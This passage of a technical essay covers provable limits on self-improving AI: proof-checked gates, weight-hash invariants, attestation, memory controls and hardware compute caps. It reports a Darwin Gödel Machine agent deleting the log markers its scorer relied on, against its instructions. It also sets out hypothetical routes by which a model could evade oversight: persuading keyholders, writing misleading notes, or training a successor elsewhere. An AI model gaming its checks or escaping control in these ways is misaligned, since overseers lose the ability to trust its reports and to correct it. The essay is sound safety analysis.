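Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the fidelity claim is only that the original rules could have proved every formula the new checker accepts, not that those formulas are true. Davis and Myreen addressed truth separately, using another proof assistant, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, meaning its rules lead only to true conclusions, that its 1,700-line kernel follows that logic, and that the machine code beneath it runs the kernel correctly. The result still depends on HOL4, the model of the processor, and a small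 unverified program that starts the system.

Milawa's new checkers make proofs shorter, but no level can prove anything that the original rules could not prove in principle.

An AI system could have more freedom if an unchanging checker judged its actions. In the file-management example, A and B could send every action to a gatekeeper that requires a proof in T that the action is safe. Engineers can then prove the invariant "every action that has taken effect had a proof that the gatekeeper accepted" from the gatekeeper's code and isolation, whatever A becomes. People still have to decide whether T and its definition of safety are right, but no agent has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. The AI system must have no way to change the gatekeeper, and it can't replace T even with a better formal system.

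*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that runs AI agents. A checker exhaustively searches a bounded model for any way to bypass the safety controls, and the self-improvement process can only tighten its own limits. The core safety property held through six further releases. The developers also tested the checker on deliberately broken models to confirm that it could detect a failure. As usual, the search covers only the bounded model, not the software itself.

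### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps the Gödel machine's aim but replaces proofs with tests. It improves a programming agent, which consists of a language model and scaffolding, the surrounding code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent can rewrite the scaffolding, but the model's weights stay fixed.

The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round:

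1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. These scores are low by late-2026 standards, but the gains came entirely from changes to the scaffolding.

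In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used tools, such as software tests, that they had never run. The scoring code detected these false claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault. It removed the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to, so the scoring code could no longer detect the false claims.

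The agent could alter the evidence used to score it, although the procedure for choosing and scoring agents was fixed. An outside checker therefore needs control of its evidence as well as its code. The *Darwin Godel Machine* paper reports no signs of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents the system produced, but warns that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety.

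### Self-improving coding agents since then

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose one agent scores 40% and its descendants average 35%, while another scores 30% and its descendants average 50%. A search that favours high scores would build on the first agent, although the second has the better descendants. Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by how well all its descendants perform.

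Other systems have fewer fixed parts. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent modifies its code as it runs. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents also makes the procedure that generates improvements editable. This may produce better agents, but it leaves less fixed code on which to base a guarantee.

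Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also found limits to what changes in scaffolding can achieve. The agent's main safety measure is to let people and an overseeing AI model watch everything it does. The paper describes this as clearly inadequate on its own for a system that also updates its weights. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that companies working on self-improving AI are still raising hundreds of millions.

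### How often a gate may be wrong

If a system keeps proposing changes to itself, even rare mistakes by the gate that approves them add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that operates forever. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if that change is dangerous. The sum of the δ_n must be finite, which keeps total risk bounded. The corresponding sum for beneficial changes must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

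A gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition. If it accepts one in 1,000 dangerous changes, about ten get through for every 10,000 proposed. The error rate has to keep falling, for instance as δ_n = 0.01/n², whose sum over all n is about 0.016.

This is hard for a classifier, which judges a change by measurable features. If no combination of features is more than 100 times as common among beneficial changes as among dangerous ones, the classifier accepts beneficial changes at most 100 times as often as dangerous ones. With a total risk of 0.016, it would accept fewer than two improvements on average, however long it ran.

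In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a small self-improving neural controller, and all of them failed the two conditions. The conditions are stricter than many developers need, since a system that will make only 1,000 changes can tolerate a small constant error rate. A gate with a sound verifier avoids the conflict between the conditions because it can keep accepting improvements without adding to the risk, provided the specification and the formal model are right.

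### Can safety survive every rewrite?

Some programs defeat a gatekeeper by running it on their own code, and self-modifications can defeat one in a similar way. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a change that is an improvement exactly when the gatekeeper rejects it, and compares this to the way agents game their evaluators. Even a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list that contains one will sometimes fail.

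In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The paper describes self-modification as a procedure Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). Its main theorem about self-modifying systems is that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

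The theorem assumes that Φ depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. It also assumes that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the update, and that the update makes at least one safe program, q, unsafe.

The proof uses the halting problem in the same way as the earlier results on gatekeepers. For any program M, one can build a program that runs M silently and then behaves like q if M stops. This program goes from safe to unsafe after the update if and only if M stops. If M never stops, the program produces nothing and is unsafe both before and after the update.

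The proof is correct, but like those results it covers every possible program, while developers need an answer only for the versions they intend to run. Its assumption about silent programs also looks odd for a capability limit, since a program that sends nothing obeys a 200-kilobyte limit. The assumption is easy to repair, because the same argument works if the silent program is safe and stays safe.

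The corollary that supports Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion has a more serious problem. According to the corollary, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be safe, even when x is known to be safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. The corollary holds for some other update procedures, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

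Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI system would be a self-modifying general system too. A weaker supervisor could examine only a finite sample of behaviour, and the system could misbehave outside that sample. This objection is sound for benchmark tests like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it doesn't apply to a fixed proof checker, because one finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it did for the 200-kilobyte counter.

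Suppose, then, that a system updates itself as follows:

> Write a new version. If a fixed, sound checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe, switch to it. Otherwise keep the present version.

If the first version is safe, so is every later one, and the system can keep changing for as long as it finds proofs. The theorem doesn't apply because this procedure never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem but reduces the system's ability to improve itself. Here the system loses every improvement for which it can't find a proof. That may be acceptable for changes to ordinary code, but for a large language model it would currently rule out almost any change to the weights.

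## Preventing a deployed model from changing itself

Nobody can yet prove that a change to a large language model's weights is safe, so a company may prefer to forbid the model to change itself and leave every change to people. Such a ban has to stop the model from altering its weights, altering the stored memory and instructions it reads at the start of a task, rewriting the surrounding code that controls its tools and permissions, and training a successor, which would leave its own files untouched.

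Aircraft and nuclear plants keep their approved design until someone certifies a new one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why AI systems are harder to keep unchanged. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and new scaffolding change a system's behavior, and the supplier of the underlying model may update it without notice.

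### An invariant for the weights

Suppose a company runs a model with 500 gigabytes of weights on a server with eight GPUs. Five employees hold signing keys, and new weights need signatures from three of them.

The server identifies approved weights by their hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more files than hashes, but nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash as a given file.

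The keyholder creates a digital signature for a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody knows how to forge a signature without the private key.

The formal model of the server has four parts:

- L, the contents of the memory that holds the weights
- a, the approved hash
- v, the version number of the latest approved update
- r, a switch that is 1 when the model may run and 0 otherwise

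The invariant is:

> If r = 1, then hash(L) = a. The value of a is either the one set at installation or one that three keyholders have signed.

The server starts with r = 0, so the invariant holds at the beginning. The proof then checks each permitted operation.

| Operation | What the server does | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Sets r = 0 and clears L | With r = 0, L can be anything, and a stays the same |
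| Load | Sets r = 0, copies a file into L, blocks further writes, hashes the copy, and sets r = 1 only if the result equals a | r becomes 1 only if hash(L) = a |
| Answer a query | Reads L and writes only to separate working memory | L, a and r stay the same |
| Update | Checks for three valid signatures on a new hash and a version number above v, then sets r = 0, clears L and stores both | r = 0, and three keyholders have signed the new a |
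| Anything else | Refuses | Nothing changes |

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of operations, whatever the model writes in its answers.

The server hashes the copy in memory because an attacker could swap a file on disk after the check but before the copying. The version number stops anyone from resubmitting an old signed update to bring back weights that the company has withdrawn. L must also include adapters, which are small files of extra weights that fine-tune a model. If the server hashed only the main file, an adapter could change the model's behaviour without changing the hash.

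Answering a query is the hardest operation to verify, because an ordinary GPU keeps weights and working data in the same writable memory. A bug in any program that runs on the GPU could therefore overwrite the weights. Engineers would have to verify all those programs or find hardware that blocks writes to the weights.

Gekker and colleagues propose such hardware as part of their secure weight module. It would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for everything else, connected only by fixed pathways. The chip would run only the operations needed to answer queries. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, which should also make it easier to verify than a GPU. They expect the complete module to take several years.

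Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a similar case for physical limits on robots. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does. Likewise, if no wire leads from the working area back to the weight store, no program can write to the store.

### Secure boot and remote attestation

The proof assumes that the server runs the loading program the engineers verified. If someone replaces that program with one that skips the hash check, the proof no longer applies.

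Secure boot prevents this. When the server starts, the processor first runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks its successor in the same way, until the loading program starts.

Someone elsewhere, such as a customer or an auditor, can't see whether this happened. Remote attestation gives them evidence:

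1. The customer sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The processor takes the hashes of the software it loaded at launch and signs them together with the random number. It uses a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the verified software. The random number rules out an old report.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the server confidential data, or the key that decrypts the weights.

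The report identifies the software, and the proof establishes what that software can do. Without a proof, the report might only show that the server is running a known program, which could still have an undiscovered bug. The report covers the weights only if the loading program adds their hash to it. A business that rents a model could then refuse to send queries until it receives a report with the approved hash, which would protect it from the unannounced updates that Lee and colleagues describe.

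### Keyholders and other things the proof takes for granted

The trusted computing base of this design includes:

- the hash function and the signature scheme
- the processor, its start-up program and the loading program, unless separate proofs cover them
- the GPU, its internal software and anything else that can write to the weight memory
- the manufacturer that certifies the attestation keys
- the physical security of the server
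- the keyholders and the computers on which they sign

Researchers have found weaknesses in several of these. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto used a row-hammer attack to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, and a single flip was enough to ruin an image classifier. Such a flip breaks the invariant without using any of the operations in the table. Error-correcting memory makes this harder, and the server can rehash the weights periodically to limit how long altered weights stay in use. Other researchers showed that year that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an unprotected machine pass as protected.

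The keyholders are also a weak point. They sign a hash, a string of 64 letters and digits that they can't interpret. They rely on other software to identify the file it belongs to and report how that file performed in tests, and an AI model may have written that software. The model could also persuade them to sign. An update with three valid signatures satisfies the invariant even if all three people were deceived.

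Gekker and colleagues warn that replacing some keyholders with AI agents weakens the protection, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks. If two reviewers each miss one bad update in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss about one in 10,000. If they always miss the same updates, that rises to one in 100, the same as with a single reviewer.

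### What a company could buy in 2026

Parts of this design are already available. In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released a stable version of a free tool for signing AI models. A signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not which weights a GPU later has in its memory.

AI chips offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the cloud company that owns the server shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. On recent NVIDIA systems, this environment extends from the CPU to the GPUs, and the hardware encrypts the links between them.

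The protection slows a model that only answers queries only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering queries and 10–13% in training, where the chips exchange more encrypted data.

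Poorly configured software lost 30–40% of its performance in confidential mode, mainly because each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. Recording the commands once and sending them as a single unit cut the penalty to 4%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the older H100 chip.

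Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured performance and did not check whether the hardware is secure.

Confidential computing protects the software inside the trusted environment from whoever runs the machine, but a model that tries to change its own weights is already inside that environment. If the model finds a bug in the program that serves it, the encryption around both of them won't stop it from exploiting the bug. Confidential computing can also make the model harder to monitor. NVIDIA's profiling tool turns off its GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data, and Gekker and colleagues list the lack of suitable monitoring tools among the obstacles to wider use.

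They also note that the industry has no common attestation standard for chips from different manufacturers. An attestation report also does not show that the GPU computed its results correctly. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes using a trusted processor to check a GPU's attention computations.

### Memory can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed

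A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and the server adds these notes to the text each time. Suppose an agent writes "The operator has approved all deletions, so don't ask again" in its notes. The next day it deletes files without asking, even though the hash of its weights has matched throughout.

Engineers can protect fixed instructions the same way they protect weights, by storing an approved hash and requiring signatures for changes. Notes are harder to protect because the agent needs to write them. The strongest rule is to erase them after every task, so that each task starts from an approved state. This rule is easy to specify and prove, but the agent is less useful without its notes from earlier tasks.

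A compromise is to let the agent fill in a form with fixed choices. A form with ten questions and four possible answers to each has 4^10, or about a million, possible states, and engineers could test the model's behaviour in a large share of them. Free text has far too many possible states for that, but engineers can still prove that the server logs every change and can restore any earlier version. That helps people investigate afterwards, though it doesn't limit how the notes affect the model's behaviour.

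The agent can also keep notes outside its official memory. It might leave a comment in a program it is editing, or send an email that it will read in a later task. A proof that no notes remain after a task ends would have to cover every place the agent can write to and later read from.

### New programs inside approved ones

Secure boot can also cover the scaffolding, so that the server starts only approved versions of the programs that call the model and run its tools. If the agent's job never requires new code, this works almost as well as it does for the weights.

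Most programming agents routinely write and run code. The server may have approved the Python interpreter, the program that executes Python code, but the interpreter will run any script the agent gives it. A script could call the model repeatedly with new instructions and pass results between calls, which would make it new scaffolding even though the hash of every approved program still matches.

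Engineers can instead prove a narrower invariant, which lets the agent write any code but prevents that code from changing the programs that enforce its limits or the records those programs rely on. This rule would forbid what an agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where it deleted the markers that the scoring code used to detect false claims. The proof then depends on isolating the agent's code from the enforcing programs and their records, as with seL4.

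*Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) describes a commercial platform that follows the same principle, though without a published proof. NVIDIA launched it in September 2026. The platform uses a separate processor, outside the agent's software, to enforce limits, and it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. The separation should make the limits harder to tamper with, but operators still have to define which behaviour calls for quarantine.

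### A successor on another machine

If the model trains a new network, the rule for weights also prevents the company's own server from loading that network as the deployed model, because the new network's hash is not on the server's approved list. Hardware that can only answer queries would make the training harder.

However, the theorem covers only one server, and the model could use another. It might rent one with a stolen password or persuade someone to run a training program. The 200-kilobyte limit on outgoing data would stop it from copying its 500 gigabytes of weights, which are 2.5 million times too large. But a simple program for training a language model takes only a few hundred lines, or about 20 kilobytes, which is well under the limit.

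Someone could also train a successor on the model's ordinary answers, a method called distillation. Gekker and colleagues consider preventing this an open problem, even when the weights are locked inside their proposed module. A company could limit how many answers it gives each user, but the model must answer some questions to be useful, and any answer could be used as training data.

### What a limit on AI research could attach to

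AI companies use their models to help build successors, so a model inside one doesn't need to smuggle anything out. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, but about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole.

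Other measurements suggest partial automation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own figure. Agents do worse at finding new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match a recent human discovery about training methods, which they had never seen, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains.

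The balance may be shifting quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress. His claim and the October finding can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to research while people remain the bottleneck.

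A law or company policy can't simply turn these percentages into a limit that a computer enforces. Someone has to judge whether a person "steered" a code change or Claude "led" a project. A provable limit needs an event that a machine can recognise:

| Event | Rule a machine can check | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the training code | Every change carries a human signature | People sign without reading |
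| Use of computing time | Jobs started by AI agents use at most B GPU-hours a month in total | An employee starts a job on an agent's behalf |
| The start of a large training run | Every run above a set size carries three signatures | Someone splits the run into smaller jobs |
| Loading new weights | Every machine runs only weights with an approved hash | Someone uses a machine outside the scheme |

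The rule for code changes seems closest to the 88% figure, but it would be the easiest to follow without real review. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. If AI multiplies the number of changes by ten, the engineer has less than two and a half minutes for each. People could still sign every change, even if they no longer understood most of them. Gekker and colleagues expect tired reviewers to start approving agents' requests automatically.

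Computing time is easier to limit because the system that assigns jobs to GPUs already tracks it. The program would work like the 200-kilobyte counter but count GPU-hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at DeepMind already control part of the computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the size of that part. A cap would limit how many experiments the agents can run, but not how much they learn from each one.

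Under the rule for loading weights, agents could design and train a successor, but it couldn't take over their research until people approved it. The company would have to enforce the rule on its research machines as well as on those that serve customers. Researchers load experimental weights many times a day, so they would probably need an exemption for small models or short tests. The company would then have to prevent a successor from doing useful research under that exemption.

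## Chips that enforce a limit on training compute

A company can limit the compute used in its training runs through the software that assigns jobs to GPUs, but whoever controls that software can remove the limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the limit into the hardware, so that even the owner of the chips could not exceed it. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Dalrymple had the original idea, and ARIA commissioned the work.

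Some laws already use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such rules rely on figures from developers, and that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check them.

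### How long 10^26 operations take

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, but a training job uses only about 40% of that, partly because chips have to wait for data.

- In one second, the chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP.
- In one day, or 86,400 seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10^19.
- The whole job therefore takes 10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19), or about 2.9 million chip-days.

That is 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. A single chip would need about 7,900 years, so a limit on each chip's own work would never take effect. The count has to include a job's work on every chip it uses.

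### The guarantee processor, the interlock and the enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small computer beside the AI chip. It measures the chip's work, applies the rules and signs reports with a secret key. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends publishing the processor's complete design so that anyone can look for backdoors. A manufacturer could do this without revealing how the much larger AI chip works.

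The interlock places the guarantee processor on the only route into and out of the AI chip, where it can record all data and instructions, hold them back, or encrypt them so that only approved chips can read them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links of an NVIDIA H100 would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. For existing servers, they suggest replacing the network card, which already handles the traffic to other servers.

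A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. One design has a fine wire mesh in its walls and sensors that detect the electrical change when someone cuts or drills through the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging a large capacitor into it. Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades, but an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape without creating an opening that an attacker could use.

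### Adding up operations across chips

Petrie and Aarne sketch a method in which each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds.

1. At the start, each chip restarts to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to 0.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor raises that count.
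3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole list.
4. When data arrives, the receiving guarantee processor adds any sources missing from its own list. For each source on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If each chip keeps a list with a separate entry for each source, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly total 3,000. A list with a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange in training.

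In a job on 10,000 chips that regularly share results, each entry reaches about 10^22 FLOP as the total approaches the limit of 10^26. The guarantee processors then block any operation that would take the total over the limit, including merging models. For example, if two clusters have each used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train separate models, both are within the limit, but the processors would block a merger because the combined model's training compute would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

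The developer would keep the weights from the last permitted step, but using them also takes computation. If the rule added that computation to the total used in training, a model trained up to the limit could not answer a single question. The rule needs an exemption for inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, so the guarantee processor has to distinguish inference from training.

The method also assumes that the guarantee processor can count the operations its chip has done. It could read the chip's built-in performance counters, examine the programs sent to the chip, or estimate the number from power use. To catch false reports, it could redo a random sample of the work. If it rechecks one in every 200 declared operations and an operator has falsified 1,000, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one.

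### Splitting the job or mislabelling it

A developer might lie about what its chips are doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that says it uses 20% of its data centre for training and 80% for inference, when it is using all of it for one training run. With 100,000 chips, the run would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 145 days, but the company would declare exactly 10^26 FLOP. Counting through the interlock should expose this, because the lists follow the data whatever the company calls the job.

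If inference is exempt, the limit again depends on whether a job is labelled training or inference. A rule could require exempt jobs to leave the weights unchanged and to send out only small amounts of data. But modern training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Most of the work is generating answers, which looks like inference. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their method may miss the compute used in failed attempts, because a chip passes on its compute count only when it sends its result.

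A developer could also split the run into stages by training up to the limit, exporting the weights, and bringing them back in as "outside data" with no history. Petrie and Aarne would let in large amounts of data only if an auditor had inspected the data or it was at least three months old. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then take ten stages with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the computing time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) The waiting rule would slow the developer considerably but wouldn't prevent the larger run.

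Splitting training by subject is harder to stop. Ten models of 10^26 FLOP each could specialise in different fields, with a simple program sending each question to the right one. The models never exchange data, so no list includes their combined training compute. Petrie and colleagues expect a system of smaller models to be less intelligent than one large model with the same total compute, and suggest lowering the limit to account for such systems.

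### Licences that expire and limits on links

Simpler designs avoid most of this counting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence digitally signed by a regulator. The licence has to expire because an owner could block a shutdown signal. In one version that Ansari reviews, a chip without a licence falls back to 1% of its normal speed. Another version spreads 10,000 small licence checkers across the chip, so that an attacker would have to disable them all. At 40,000 transistors each, the checkers would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

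A licence controls whether a chip runs, but not what it computes. If licences last 90 days, 100,000 chips can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the next renewal. The regulator has to find out from another source whether the owner deserves a new licence.

Another way to limit training compute is to restrict the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections, so a chip could allow these only within a fixed group and slow all other traffic. One proposal limits that traffic to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A group of 256 chips would need about 31 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The restriction is easy to specify, and chips within the group could run any program.

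But newer training methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take up about 20 gigabytes, which a link of 1 gigabyte per second can carry in 20 seconds. If the groups exchange updates once an hour, they spend less than 1% of their time on the transfer. Larger models are harder to train this way, but a limit on links looks like a weaker barrier each year.

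### What a proof would add

Chip designers have used formal verification for decades, largely because of a division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered in 1994. The division circuit used a lookup table in which five entries that should have been 2 were 0. As a result, the processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 / 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the error would affect only one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

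AMD soon had its K5 processor's division routine proved correct in the proof assistant ACL2. Intel built up its own verification teams, and for the 2008 Core i7 it relied on proof instead of testing as the main check on the arithmetic circuits. Division suits proof because its specification is short. The output must be the exact quotient, correctly rounded.

A guarantee processor would be small enough to verify in a similar way. Designers could try to prove that its counts never fall, that it blocks every operation over the limit, that its secret key never leaves it, and that it accepts new rules only with enough valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of NVIDIA's on-chip controllers already appears to be formally verified.

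The counter would need enough bits to avoid failing as the 200-kilobyte counter did with only eight. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10^19, which one chip in the example would pass in less than 13 hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits for each count, enough for about 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

The method for adding up counts could also be proved correct. The invariant would be that chip A's list shows at least as much work for chip B as could have influenced the data now on A. This stays true when a chip computes, because its own count rises with every operation, and when it receives data, because the sender's list comes with the data and the receiver keeps the higher count for each chip. If the guarantee processors block every step that would bring a list's total above 10^26 operations, no result on these chips can have taken more than that to produce.

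The argument fails if a chip sends its list first and continues computing while the data follows, because the later data may contain work that the list leaves out. Petrie and Aarne fix this by adding a margin to the list for this work and halting the transmission if the chip exceeds the margin. A proof attempt would catch such timing errors, which are easy to miss in testing.

Problems would remain in the specification. The H100 can do almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, and a rule that counted only floating-point operations would miss them. The program that estimates how many operations a job will perform also needs an accurate account of what GPU instructions do. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the startup SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language, in Lean.

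AI can help with the proofs. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and Alam, 2026) surveys tools for this and tries them on an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. It concludes that AI can speed up the work considerably, but engineers still need simulation and formal reasoning to confirm its output.

None of these proofs covers the manufactured chip. A factory could add a hidden circuit that the published design doesn't contain. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design, or a device could use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. Someone could also divert AI chips before the guarantee processor is attached. Even a chip that faithfully copies a proved design can fail under attack. For example, an attacker who changes the voltage while a processor checks a signature may cause it to accept an invalid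 one. The proof assumes that the circuits work normally, so protection against this depends on the enclosure and its sensors.

Dalrymple makes a stronger claim for proof in *flexHEG*, a talk given under the name Davidad. He says DARPA's HACMS project showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. HACMS did not show this, since some of the software on its aircraft had no proof. His original plan for flexHEG called for bug-free software and an unbreakable enclosure. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, later judged key parts of that plan infeasible for early versions and recommended occasional physical inspections.

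### Does a compute cap limit capability?

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call training compute an important but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. One reason is that training becomes more efficient over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP run from two years earlier.

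A fixed cap would therefore slow progress without stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. With an eightfold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 128-fold. Under a cap, only the eightfold gain would remain. These figures are rough. Epoch estimates a halving time of 5 to 14 months, which gives an efficiency gain of between 3 and 28 times over two years, and its estimate covers models only up to 2023.

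Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. Ansari lists four loopholes in legal compute thresholds that earlier researchers had identified. The counting method would close some of them:

| Way around a legal threshold | Effect of counting on the chips |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model trained below the threshold | Counted, because the weights carry their history |
| Enlarge a trained model and train it further | Counted in the same way |
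| Train a new model on a larger model's answers | Counted if the answers stay within the system |
| Let the model compute for longer on each question | Not counted if inference is exempt |

Later training can use as much compute as the initial stage. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning on the scale of its initial training. A limit that covered only initial training would miss about half the compute used to train such a model, but a compute count that stays attached to the weights would include both stages.

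The third row of the table shows how strict the method is. A single sentence from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP carries that model's entire count, so a new model that learned from the sentence would start at the limit. Developers often train on text from other models, so they would probably demand an exemption. Any exemption large enough to be useful would also help someone copy a larger model's abilities.

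The clearest gap in a cap on training compute is that it doesn't restrict how long a model reasons before answering, which can make the model much better at difficult problems. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, an answer takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, still 500 million times less than the training limit.

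The price of using AI falls partly for reasons unrelated to training efficiency, such as cheaper chips, software that serves more users at once, and smaller profit margins. A tenfold drop in price lets a user buy ten times as many answers or ten times as much reasoning, but it doesn't mean developers can train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. A regulator who used price data to adjust a training cap would probably lower it too fast, and the cap still wouldn't limit the larger number of AI systems in use.

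### Rules that can change, and who changes them

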